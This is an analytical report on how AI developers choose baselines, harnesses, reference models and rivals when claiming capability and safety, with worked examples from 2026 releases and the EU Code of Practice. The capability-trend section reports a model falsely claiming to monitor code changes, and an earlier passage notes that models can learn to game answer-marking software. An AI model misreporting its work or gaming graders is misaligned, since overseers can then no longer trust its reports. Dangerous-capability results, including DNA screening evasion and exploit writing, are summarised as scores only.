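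OpenAI discloses in a note that it ran Astra in its own harness with two changed settings, and says the changes don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3. The note doesn't mention that the scores in the neighbouring columns came from another harness. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared 99.9% with 7.8% without this caveat. If technology journalists missed the difference, many customers probably did too.

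### Weak baselines

A weak baseline is a comparison system tested below its real ability. One example, which OpenAI discloses, is Sol's score on ExploitBench (June–August 2026), a test of exploiting recent flaws in the Chrome browser. Sol scored 5.5% and Astra 39.0%, but OpenAI attributes Sol's score to the test's 300-turn limit. With similar settings, Sol scored 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. Astra's score is about seven times Sol's first score and a little over three times its second. The 11.5% score is also a flawed comparison, because according to TNW it reflects a level of reasoning that OpenAI doesn't sell for Sol.

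Research papers have the same problem, often without the disclosure. Stoltz and colleagues describe how Chandak and colleagues (2025) tried to replicate seven papers on reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good answers. Each paper compared a model before and after this training and reported that its reasoning had improved. Chandak and colleagues did not find the improvements, because the papers reported significantly lower scores for the untrained models than others already had.

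An understated starting score can make a model appear to improve when it hasn't. If a model's true score before training is 60% but a faulty test gives it 45%, a score of 60% afterwards looks like a 15-point improvement. Stoltz and colleagues suggest several ordinary causes of such errors, including the exact wording of the prompt, a limit that cuts off long text, and software that fails to recognize a correct answer. The last is a particular problem in studies of training, because a model may learn only to write its answers in the form the marking software expects, and the researchers may mistake this for better reasoning.

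A larger review, by McGreivy and Hakim (2024), covered 76 papers claiming that machine learning solves partial differential equations faster than conventional numerical methods. Scientists use these equations to describe things such as flowing air and spreading heat. Sixty of the papers (79%) understated how well the conventional methods perform. This is easy to do by accident. A conventional method usually runs faster if the user accepts a rougher answer, so comparing a rough machine-learning solution with a very precise conventional one makes machine learning look faster than it is.

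The 79% could arise even if most of these researchers had no wish to mislead anyone, because people tend to work harder on improving their own system than the alternative, and they are more likely to look for a mistake when the result disappoints them. The sample also matters, because McGreivy and Hakim looked at papers that claimed a win, and a researcher who tests the conventional method properly is less likely to have a win to report. Weak baselines would therefore be common among such papers even if they were much rarer in the field as a whole.

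These findings don't give a rate for AI developers' release reports. Seven papers are too few to represent even research on reinforcement learning, and equation solvers have little in common with commercial chatbots. But the mechanism applies to any developer that reruns a rival's model, because the developer knows its own model better and wants it to win. Copying the rival's best published score reduces the risk of understating the rival's performance, but the two models are then tested under less similar conditions.

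### The case for testing each model in its own best setup

OpenAI argues in its July post that a shared harness can favor some models over others. OpenAI trains its models to keep their private reasoning during a long task, and its products work that way. A harness that discards the reasoning tests a model under conditions that never occur in normal use, and it will lower the score less for a rival that depends less on its earlier reasoning. OpenAI therefore recommends comparing models with the settings that best match real use.

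The argument is strong when the question is what customers will get, because a customer would have no reason to choose the Standard harness for Astra. ARC Prize spent $26,098 on the Standard run, which scored 62.7%, and $18,817 on the Provider Adapter run, which scored 99.9%. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens.

ARC Prize has different reasons for its Standard harness. It believes that a future AI system with human-level generality should be able to solve the games through a minimal interface, and it wants to compare different companies' models under the same conditions. A customized harness can also hide a lack of generality. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar game.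 Much of the skill in the first result evidently came from the people who built the harness.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, thinks testers shouldn't use a harness made for the benchmark but may use general settings that any customer can switch on. Responding to OpenAI's July results, he acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue". The Decoder reports that he accepts this if the tester clearly states the settings and the cost. By this standard, Astra's 99.9% is a legitimate score, but the 30.2% beside it is a problem because Opus 5 did not have the equivalent features of Anthropic's software.

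Nobody knows what the margin would be if Opus 5 had used the Provider Adapter. NVIDIA reports that Opus 5 reached 100% inside NVIDIA's own agent system, which would erase Astra's lead. That system does much more than manage a long history, so it is not equivalent to the Provider Adapter, but the result shows that Opus 5 can score far above 30.2% with help.

Even scores from a shared harness may not be fully comparable. The Decoder says ARC Prize may have connected to OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had. If so, Sol's 7.8% and Opus 5's 30.2% were not fully comparable, even though both were official scores. Using the same harness for every model is good evidence of fairness, but someone still has to check that it gives each model the same features.

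Which design is better depends on what the developer wants to claim:

| Claim | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Our model does better than the rival on equal terms | The same harness, effort, attempts and limits for both |
| Customers will get better results from our product | Each model in the setup its developer sells, with the cost and time of each |
| Our new model improves on our last one | The same setup for both |
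| Our new product improves on our last one | Each model in the setup customers had |
| Our model can do this task | The model's best setup, which needs no comparison model |

OpenAI's statement that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 is a claim of the last kind, and the 99.9% score supports it. The claim that Astra leads Opus 5 on equal terms has to be based on the 62.7% score. To show how much better off a customer would be with Astra, OpenAI would need a score for Opus 5 with Anthropic's features switched on, which its table doesn't include.

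## Safety claims made relative to another model

A fair test can show that one model is safer than another without showing that either is safe enough to release. But developers use such comparisons to advertise models and also to justify releasing them, which some of the rules they follow allow.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Developers make four kinds of claim about how safe a new model is, and each needs its own evidence:

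| Claim | What the developer must compare the model with | What the comparison leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Safer than its predecessor | The earlier model, under the same conditions | Whether either model is safe |
| Safer than rivals | The rivals that do best on that safety test | Whether the whole industry is too risky |
| Adds little risk to what is already available | The most useful help a malicious person could already get | How much harm that help already makes possible |
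| Below a danger threshold | A limit fixed in advance | Whether the limit is in the right place |

The third claim is that a release has low marginal risk, meaning that it adds little to the harm people could already do without it.

None of these claims implies another. The invented model that complied with 12% of harmful requests was safer than its predecessor, but it was less safe than the best rival and exceeded its developer's 10% limit. If every rival complied with 30%, the same model would be the safest on the market and still exceed the limit. A model can also stay within the limit but be less safe than its predecessor, for example if it complies with 8% of harmful requests and its predecessor complied with 4%.

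Marginal risk depends on who can use a model as well as on what it can do. Suppose a rival's model writes working attack software in 10% of attempts, but only 50 vetted security companies can use it. A new model that succeeds in 5% of attempts and is open to everyone looks safer on the test, but it may add more risk because most criminals had nothing like it before. A model as dangerous as one that anyone can already download adds little risk, but its danger may still be far over any sensible limit.

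A developer can argue that a new model is below a safety limit by showing that its predecessor was below the limit and that the new model does no worse on the same test. This argument works only if someone measured the predecessor against the limit.

A claim that a model is safer than its predecessor may hold only when safeguards are on. CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real software. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a model from May 2026, Anthropic reports that it reproduced 78.8% of the flaws without safeguards, compared with 73.1% for its predecessor, Opus 4.7. With safeguards on, the figures were 1.0% for Opus 4.8 and 7.1% for Opus 4.7. On this test, the newer model is therefore safer while its safeguards hold, but slightly more dangerous if someone gets past them.

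### When a stronger comparison model is flattering

On a test of dangerous ability, a new model looks unremarkable next to a strong comparison model and much more dangerous next to a weak one. Developers therefore look better on these tests when they choose a strong comparison model, whereas on ordinary capability tests a weak one makes the new model look better.

For example, Anthropic tested whether models could turn 50 kinds of crash found in an old version of Firefox into a working attack. Without safeguards, Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8% of 250 attempts, Opus 4.7 in 1.2%, and the more capable Claude Mythos Preview in 70.8%. Opus 4.8 therefore succeeded about seven times as often as its predecessor and about an eighth as often as Mythos Preview. Anthropic published both comparisons, though the first would be more useful for selling Opus 4.8 to security researchers and the second for arguing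 that it was safe to release.

Mythos Preview is the less useful comparison for judging the effect on the public, because Anthropic had given only selected organizations access to it. For a criminal limited to Anthropic's public models, the relevant increase was from 1.2% to 8.8%. The safeguards mattered more than either comparison, because neither Opus model scored any points when they were on.

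On tests of behaviour, such as how often a model helps with harmful requests, a model looks safer when compared with a badly behaved one, however capable that other model is. McCaslin and colleagues note that companies have sometimes made their models look more capable by comparing them with rivals' outdated scores, and that similar problems could arise with safety results. An outdated score would make a new model look safer by comparison if the rival has since become better at refusing harmful requests. On a test of hacking ability, it would make the new model look more dangerous by comparison if the rival has since become better at hacking.

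A developer that wants its model to look harmless gains by testing its own model carelessly, whereas one that wants its model to look capable gains by testing the rival carelessly. A low score on a dangerous task is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. For this reason, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, treats the result of any one-time attempt to draw out a leading model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model can do.

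### How a series of comparisons can hide a rising risk

Suppose a company lets each new model comply with harmful requests up to 3 percentage points more often than its predecessor. If the first model complies with 5% of them and every release uses the full allowance, the next six comply with 8%, 11%, 14%, 17%, 20% and 23%. The company truthfully reports that each model passed, but the last is more than four times as likely to comply as the first.

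Each model that passes becomes the standard for the next one, so the company reaches 23% by accepting a 3-point increase six times, without ever deciding that 23% is acceptable. A fixed limit of 10% would have stopped the second release, at 11%, and so would a rule that compared every new model with the original.

The same thing can happen without a written allowance. If a company tests each model on 1,000 requests, an increase from 5% to 7% is not statistically significant by the usual standard. The company could therefore report "no significant change" six times in a row while the rate rose from 5% to 17%, two points at a time.

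If developers compare each new model with the most capable one available on tests of dangerous ability, they can report every year that the new model is weaker than the best, even as the best becomes more dangerous. Comparing models with humans can reveal this. On a virology test that includes images, Anthropic reports a score of 0.470 for Opus 4.8 and 0.574 for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 scored lower than Mythos Preview, but both scored more than twice the human expert average of 0.221. Anthropic publishes the experts' score and treats any model that reaches it as notably capable.

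The comparison model can also change quickly. On Anthropic's index of general capability, Mythos Preview scored 158.3 when Anthropic used it as the reference for Opus 4.8. Within months, the company cited the stronger Opus 5.5 as reassurance about Sonnet 5.5, which scored almost ten points higher than Mythos Preview had. The two scores may come from different sets of tests, so the exact gap is uncertain.

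A developer can reasonably use increasingly capable reference models over time if it has thoroughly assessed each one and found it safe enough. It can then apply that finding to a weaker model. The danger is a chain of models in which each one passed only because it resembled the one before.

### Mythos Preview as the reference for Claude Opus 4.8

Anthropic had assessed Mythos Preview thoroughly, using expert testers and uplift trials, which measure how much better people do a task with a model than without it. It concluded that the model had not crossed its CB-2 threshold, the ability to replace the scarce specialists a team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic ran only automated tests and applied the same conclusion, because the new model was no more capable overall.

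However, Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos Preview on two of the biological tests. One measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past the screening used by companies that make DNA to order. Opus 4.8 succeeded for seven of ten pathogens and Mythos Preview for none. Anthropic believes its grading software wrongly penalized a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview. If so, the reference model's faulty score made Opus 4.8 look more alarming than it was. Anthropic says it doesn't base threshold decisions on this test.

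In the other test, a model predicts how well RNA sequences will work. Opus 4.8 scored 0.786 and Mythos Preview 0.768. Anthropic then added a measure covering only the top 5% of sequences, on which Opus 4.8 scored −0.029 and Mythos Preview 0.214. Its reason, that a laboratory would make only the most promising sequences, is sensible. But a company that adds a measure after an unwelcome result has more freedom to reach the conclusion it prefers. Anthropic limited that freedom by continuing to apply its formal benchmarks to the original measure, on which Opus 4.8 beat at least 90% of the human participants.

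The two models also differed in who could use them. A finding that Mythos Preview posed little risk to the world when only a few organizations had access doesn't automatically cover a model sold to the public. Anthropic therefore also considered whether Opus 4.8 might undermine research at other AI companies or decisions in major governments. It judged the overall risk from misaligned models to be "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". That wording avoids the ratchet because it includes both the current level of risk and the direction of change.

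Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic must publish a risk analysis when a model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. Several small gains can together trigger a new analysis, because the comparison is with models Anthropic has analysed, not necessarily the last one it released. But if even a brief analysis counts, each system card could raise the baseline for the next model.

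### Anthropic's capability trend

Anthropic also compares how fast its models are improving with how fast they improved before, to check whether AI is dramatically accelerating AI research. Such an acceleration is one of two ways a model can cross the threshold for automated research in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The other is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

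The method uses the Anthropic ECI, the company's version of an index that combines many test scores into one number. Anthropic plots the scores of its most capable models over time and compares the earlier and later slopes. If the index rose by 10 points a year and then by 20, the ratio of the slopes would be 2. In its assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic looked for a sustained doubling of progress that it could attribute to AI and did not find one.

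Anthropic calculated Opus 4.8's score from 11 tests instead of the 25 it had used for previous launches. The model scored 155.5, between Opus 4.7 at 154.1 and Mythos Preview at 158.3 on the same tests. The slopes include only models that were Anthropic's best at the time, so no model weaker than Mythos Preview could have changed them, however much it sped up Anthropic's research. Adding Opus 4.8 left the slopes unchanged, but this is not evidence about the model itself. Anthropic's main evidence came from its employees' daily work with the model, which failed in ways the company would not tolerate in its staff, such as claiming to monitor code changes when it was not.

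A trend can reveal gradual change that separate comparisons miss, but the slope ratio measures acceleration. It would stay at 1 if capability rose steadily to a dangerous level, so Anthropic would still need its fixed thresholds to decide when to stop.

### Safe reference models in the EU Code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains detailed rules for basing a safety decision on another model. Developers can sign the Code voluntarily as a way to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. The Commission says on its web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that it and the EU's AI Board consider the Code adequate for this purpose.

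The main rule requires developers to judge risk in absolute terms. They must define measurable levels of risk, decide in advance which are acceptable, leave a safety margin, and release a model only if its risks are acceptable. Comparison with another model is a shortcut that applies separately to each major risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons.

To use it, a developer first needs a "safe reference model". An appendix to the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced online by the Future of Life Institute, sets out the conditions. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, or the developer must have fully assessed it, found its risks acceptable and reported to the EU's AI Office. The developer must also have no other good reason to doubt that those risks are acceptable, and must know the model in detail. The Code assumes this knowledge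 for the developer's own models and for any others where the developer has everything needed for a full assessment, including the trained parameters. This requirement rules out most rivals' commercial models.

The new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm in question.
2. It scores no higher than the reference on benchmarks of general ability and of the dangerous ability concerned. The developer may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
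3. The developer knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially raise the risk, and has no other reason to expect an increase.

The developer must also allow for measurement error and gaps in its knowledge of the reference model. If that model later no longer qualifies as a reference, the developer has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped.

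For that risk, the developer doesn't have to arrange for outside evaluators to test the model before release or give them free access to it afterwards. It also doesn't have to publish a summary of its safety report for a similarly safe or safer model. It must justify the comparison to the AI Office, but the public may never see it. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk about the rules, explains the intended use with the example of a company that trains large, medium and small models together. If the company shows that the large one is safe and applies similar safeguards to the others, it can concentrate most of its effort on the large one.

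A developer could add up many "minor increases" if it could use each accepted model as the reference for the next. The Code doesn't expressly forbid this, but it requires a reference model newer than the Code to have completed the full assessment, and a model that used the shortcut has normally skipped parts of it. On a stricter reading, a model that skipped any part can't serve as a reference, so every comparison leads back to a fully assessed model and increases can't add up this way. The AI Office would have to enforce that reading.

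Models from before July 2025 are a weaker basis for comparison, because a developer can use one without having assessed it under the Code. They are useful mainly as references for small models. Current flagship models would fail the benchmark condition because they are far more capable than OpenAI's o3 or Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, which the Code's drafters named in 2025 as among the most advanced on the European market.

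### The argument for counting only marginal risk

The case for marginal risk is that if a developer withholds its model and an equally capable one is free to download, a malicious person will probably use that one instead. Withholding the new model would then prevent little harm, and honest users would lose a better tool for tutoring or programming. Strict safeguards have a similar drawback when they block legitimate work that users could do elsewhere.

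The European Commission excuses developers from the EU Code's security commitment for any model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. A thief would gain little by stealing the less capable model.

The reply is that every developer can cite the others. Suppose several companies offer models, and each model has an independent 20% chance of giving an attacker the help he needs. The attacker tries them all:

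| Models available | Chance that at least one helps | Added by the newest model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20 points |
| 2 | 36% | 16 points |
| 5 | 67% | 8 points |
| 10 | 89% | 3 points |

Each of the ten companies can truthfully say that its model adds little, because removing any one model would reduce the attacker's chances by only about 3 points. If all ten companies fixed their models, his chances would fall from 89% to zero. Real models often fail on the same requests, so the figures would differ, but contributions that each look negligible can still add up to a large shared risk.

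The argument that a model adds little risk because a similar one is already available is strongest when the alternative can be downloaded, because nobody can recall the copies. It is weaker when a rival runs the alternative on its own computers, since the rival can add safeguards or withdraw the model at any time. But if every company waits for its rivals to do so first, none will. A developer also needs to show that attackers could really use the alternative, which may be hard to obtain or less reliable than its benchmark scores would lead people to expect.

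### What developers' policies say about competitors

OpenAI's April 2025 framework takes marginal risk into account, with conditions intended to avoid encouraging companies to copy the least careful developer. If another developer releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of itself. It must first rigorously confirm the other developer's release and its lack of comparable safeguards, and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are stronger.

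The last condition limits a race to the bottom, but it doesn't set a minimum level of protection. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 50%. OpenAI could meet the condition with safeguards that stop 51%. Preventing that drop would then depend on OpenAI's own judgment about overall risk. If every company followed the same rule, none could fall below the least protective of them, but one company that didn't follow it could lead the rest to weaken their safeguards.

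Competitors can also affect ordinary release decisions. When OpenAI's internal safety group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the existing risk from other companies' dangerous models and any public evidence of how those companies protect them. The framework doesn't specifically require OpenAI to announce this step, so outsiders may struggle to tell how much a rival's release influenced the decision.

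OpenAI has relied on absolute standards in some of its most important recent decisions. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) concluded that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" threshold for hacking, a judgment that did not depend on what rivals' models could do. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the company needed more time to meet its own safety standards, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The Preparedness Framework's clauses on competitors may change, since Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

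Anthropic's policy has one important threshold that prevents a new model from looking harmless merely because rivals have released similar ones. Version 3.3 of the RSP defines this threshold, CB-2, by whether a model can replace specialists whom a weapons team would otherwise need. A footnote explains that "otherwise" means, for example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Suppose a team would succeed at a task 20% of the time with 2023 models, 50% with a rival's current model and 55% with Anthropic's new one. The new model's marginal risk looks small because it adds only 5 percentage points over the rival's model, but its uplift over the 2023 baseline is 35 points.

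The fixed baseline stops developers from using each other's releases to justify their own, but it doesn't show what a particular release would change. If the rival's model is free to download, withholding Anthropic's would lower the team's chances by only 5 points. A developer needs the 35-point figure to judge how dangerous the technology has become, and the 5-point figure to judge how much it can reduce the danger by acting alone.

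Competitors matter more in Anthropic's policy on pausing. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that, under version 3 of the policy, the company would now pause development for lack of adequate safeguards only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The reasoning resembles the case for marginal risk, because a company that pauses alone may only let a rival overtake it. The same objection also applies, because in a close race no company has a significant lead and each can cite the others as a reason to continue.

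## Whether the choice of comparison models biases developers' reports

Readers can get the wrong idea of how good a model is even if every score in a release report is accurate, because the developer chooses which other models to include. The result is selection bias, meaning that the published comparisons give a systematically different picture than all the relevant comparisons would.

Suppose a new model scores 67 on a coding test, and the five relevant rivals score 71, 68, 66, 62 and 55. This is how the new model looks when the developer prints different sets of rivals:

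| Rivals shown | New model's place | Margin over the average rival shown |
|---|---|---|
| All five | Third | +2.6 points |
| 66, 62 and 55 | First | +6.0 points |
| 71, 68, 62 and 55 | Third | +3.0 points |
| 71 and 68 | Third (last) | −2.5 points |

If the developer reports scores for only the three weakest rivals, its model moves from third place to first and its average margin more than doubles. If the test measured hacking ability and the developer wanted its model to look harmless, the developer would do better to report only the two strongest rivals, because its model would then rank last.

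### Bias without a motive

This definition of selection bias doesn't depend on why the developer chose those rivals. The developer in the example may have left out the two strongest because they came out the same week as its own model and it had no time to test them. Readers who see only the other three will still think the new model leads.

A self-serving choice can also be harmless. If the developer leaves out only the rival that scored 66, to avoid giving a competitor publicity, its model still ranks third and the average margin rises by only 0.4 points, so few readers would draw a different conclusion.

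Leaving out competing models that are irrelevant to a report's claim doesn't bias the report. For example, a developer that calls its model the best at its price can omit models that cost ten times as much.

Short tables also tend to improve a model's rank, even if the developer picks rivals at random. The new model is third in the full table. Across the ten ways to choose three of the five rivals, it comes first in one, second in six and third in three, so its rank improves in seven cases and never gets worse. Random omission doesn't bias the average margin, which varies from one choice to another but still averages 2.6 points over all ten. Missing rivals are therefore a bigger problem for a claim to lead the field than for a claim about the typical gap between models.

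### The absence of Muse Spark 1.3 from OpenAI's tables

Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on September 2, 2026, a day before OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's tables do not include Muse Spark. Meta reported a score of 75.4% on DeepSWE v1.1, a test of long software engineering tasks, and said the model beat Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at coding. A critic might infer that OpenAI left out a rival that could have embarrassed it.

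However, OpenAI had good reasons not to copy the 75.4%. According to TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding*, the score comes from a "max reasoning" setting that customers couldn't use because Meta was holding it back for extra safety testing. Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4, but It Is Still Missing* (2026) adds that Meta ran the test itself and that DeepSWE's public leaderboard did not list the result as of September 4. Even if the score is higher than Astra's on the same test, it doesn't show that Meta was selling a better coding model.

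Including the missing column might not have changed the overall picture much either. TechRepublic reports that Artificial Analysis gave the version of Muse Spark 1.3 that customers could use a score of 61 on its general index, level with Sol and behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 66. OpenAI's announcement gives Astra 61.2 on that index, and its scores for Sol and Fable 5.1 also round to 61 and 66, so the figures probably come from the same version of the index. Muse Spark 1.3 would then have appeared roughly level with Astra. OpenAI published scores for three Claude models that beat Astra on this index, so fear of another close result is a weak explanation for the omission. Muse Spark might still have beaten Astra on some of the other tests in the tables.

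Lack of time may not fully explain why OpenAI left out Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, although one day is very little time to test a rival's model. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) reports that Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on the same day as Meta's model, and OpenAI included some scores for Google's model. OpenAI also included Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released that week, so it could evidently get at least some scores for very new models. The release date also doesn't explain why OpenAI left out the earlier Muse Spark 1.2, which Google had used as a comparison model in August.

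A third possibility is that OpenAI compares its flagship only with models from the companies it considers its main competitors. Its tables leave out both xAI and Meta, as does Google's page for Gemini 4 Carbon. If OpenAI routinely chooses comparisons this way, it might have omitted Muse Spark 1.3 however well it scored. This practice could still cause selection bias whenever one of the omitted companies has the best model on a test.

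Meta's own choices are open to the same suspicion. Its *Muse Spark* page compares version 1.3 with Muse Spark 1.2, Sol and Claude Opus 5. It includes no Google or Fable models, although Fable 5.1 was five points ahead on Artificial Analysis' index. Meta may have been avoiding a stronger rival, but Fable 5.1 was also only about a day old. As with OpenAI, one omission is too little evidence to identify the reason.

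### Patterns that could separate the explanations

A researcher who examined many releases could better distinguish between these explanations, because each would produce a different pattern. If developers mostly lack time, the newest rivals should be missing whether they are strong or weak, and some should be added when the developer updates its page. If developers follow habit, the same companies should be missing year after year, whatever their scores. If developers avoid unfavourable comparisons, rivals that beat the new model should be missing more often than rivals that don't but are similarly recent, accessible and priced.

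Comparing rivals of the same age is essential, because newer models tend to be stronger. Imagine a study of 200 possible comparisons. In 100 of them the rival has been out for more than a month, and in the other 100 it is newer. The rival would beat the new model in 20 of the older cases and 60 of the newer ones. Now suppose that developers pay no attention to scores and simply include 90% of the older rivals and 30% of the newer ones:

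| | Stronger rivals included | Weaker rivals included |
|---|---|---|
| Out for more than a month | 18 of 20 (90%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Newer | 18 of 60 (30%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| All | 36 of 80 (45%) | 84 of 120 (70%) |

Timing explains the whole difference in the bottom row, although the row seems to show developers avoiding comparisons with strong competitors. The evidence for self-interest would be much stronger if developers had included 20 of the 40 weaker new rivals (50%) and only 10 of the 60 stronger ones (17%). They would still have included 30% of the newer rivals overall, but timing could not explain the gap between the weaker and stronger ones.

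A researcher would need an outside source for the scores of rivals that a release report leaves out. A general index such as Artificial Analysis' would be enough for an overall comparison. Scores on each test would be more informative, because a developer can include a rival in a table but leave its cells blank for the tests it wins. More than half of the rival cells in OpenAI's Astra tables are blank, so a study that looked only at which rivals have columns could miss much of the selection.

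A clear pattern of this kind would be evidence about developers in general, but it wouldn't show why OpenAI left out Muse Spark 1.3.

### What developers' choice of tests shows

Researchers have examined the related choice of which tests developers report. The broadest evidence comes from *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, for which Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded by hand every benchmark mentioned in the launch announcements for 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements and 89 (38.5%) in only one release.

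When only one developer uses a test, that developer can't copy rivals' scores from their announcements. Unless an outsider has tested the rivals' models, the developer has to run them itself or leave out their scores, which gives it more control over the comparison. Sometimes the developer also controls the test. Baack and colleagues found 36 benchmarks that a developer had wholly or partly created and then used on its own models.

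The 63.2% figure somewhat overstates the problem for a typical reader, because it gives a test that one company used once the same weight as AIME 2025, a mathematics competition that appeared in 46.8% of the announcements. Fragmentation was also lower among closed models, whose developers keep the trained parameters private. In their announcements, 23.7% of the benchmarks appeared in only one release, compared with 39.3% for open-weight models.

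Baack and colleagues conclude that developers use benchmarks as flexible "narrative devices" and put their market position ahead of scientific comparison. Their best evidence is that developers label the same test differently. LiveCodeBench measures coding, but developers presented it as a coding test in only 53.7% of the releases that used it. In others they listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" in one release to "Cost-efficient Intelligence" in another.

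However, the study did not check whether developers highlighted the tests on which their models did best, as they would if selection were biased in their favour. Fragmentation could also arise because developers sell different products, old tests become useless when every model scores near the maximum, and new abilities need new tests. All 12 strategic planning benchmarks in the dataset, for example, dated from 2025. The study also left out system cards, so it provides little evidence about how developers choose safety tests.

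A statistical check by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, comes closer to testing for flattering selection. They took the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks and estimated how capable each model was and how difficult each benchmark was, on a single scale. The predicted score of a model on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The method makes it possible to compare two models that have taken different tests, as long as enough other models link those tests together.

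Ho and colleagues reasoned that if developers train models for particular benchmarks, or report only flattering ones, the models should look more capable on the benchmarks developers report than on those they don't. They compared nine benchmarks that at least one of eight large developers had reported with ten that none of the eight had. All 19 dated from 2024 or later, which kept the two groups similar in difficulty.

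Models looked 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks. The best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year, so this equals less than three months of progress. The difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers repeatedly divided the benchmarks into two groups at random, the probability of a difference at least as large as the real one was 0.22 on average, and between 0.10 and 0.37 depending on which benchmark they used to fix the scale.

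This is evidence against a large distortion, but a test with only 19 benchmarks could easily miss a modest one. It could also miss selection by individual companies, because it pools all the benchmarks that any of the eight developers reported. If OpenAI reported only benchmarks that suited its models and Anthropic reported only benchmarks that suited Claude, the two companies' advantages would partly cancel out.

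Developers seem to have favourable tests to choose from. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models scored higher on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, than their general capability predicted, and lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench. The researchers call this weak evidence that the companies optimize for different abilities. Google DeepMind funded the study and employed two of its five authors, so it had an interest in the result, although the researchers published their code.

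Readers can miss differences between models when reports leave out certain tests. In a smaller audit, *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined the main result tables for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1. All four tables included coding tests, but none included any of seven well-known families of tests of how models handle long texts. The researchers then gave the models school mathematics questions buried in about 64,000 tokens of other solved problems. MiMo-V2.5-Pro answered every question correctly when it came at the end of the text, but only 68% when it came in the middle. GLM-5.1 scored 96% at the end and 98% in the middle.

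Buyers who work with long documents would want to know about that difference. But the researchers used only 50 questions for each condition. The developers also could not have reported the result, because the researchers designed the test themselves. The established tests missing from the tables might not have revealed the weakness. So although the audit shows that the tables had a gap, it doesn't show that the developers were hiding something.

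None of these three studies analysed which rivals developers compared their models with, so they don't measure bias in that choice. A developer's choice of tests is an imperfect guide to that bias, because a developer can report every popular test and leave out the strongest rival, or include all its rivals on a test it picked because its own model wins.

### Outdated models in academic research

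An old comparison model is not necessarily a sign of bias, though it often looks suspicious because last year's rival is easier to beat than this year's. Academic researchers also test outdated models, and they usually have no model to sell. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) used an AI model to identify 18,574 academic papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. It compared the strongest model in each paper with the strongest one publicly available when the researchers ran the test. It measured strength with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses Ho and colleagues' method on a different scale.

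The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind the best model available. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which are a full version and one product class apart, differ by 7.9 points. Among papers published in early 2026, the most common model was still GPT-4o, released in 2024.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could analyse gave the date of the test, so for most papers they assumed that it took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and had a model with an ECI score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. For the whole sample, the gap is 3.83 points if the delay is assumed to be a year and 14.84 if no delay is assumed.

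Academics can also have a motive to test weak models on purpose, such as wanting to show that AI is overrated. If this were common, papers with negative conclusions should have used models further behind the best available than papers with positive conclusions did. Gringras and Salahshoor found no sign of this. The estimated difference between negative and positive papers was −0.29 points (95% confidence interval −0.79 to 0.20), slightly in the opposite direction.

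The papers can still mislead readers, even if the researchers reported their results honestly. In an estimated 52.5% of the abstracts, the researchers drew conclusions about AI or language models in general rather than about the models they tested. Someone who reads that "AI fails at clinical diagnosis" and doesn't know that the researchers tested only a small, outdated model will underestimate what current models can do.

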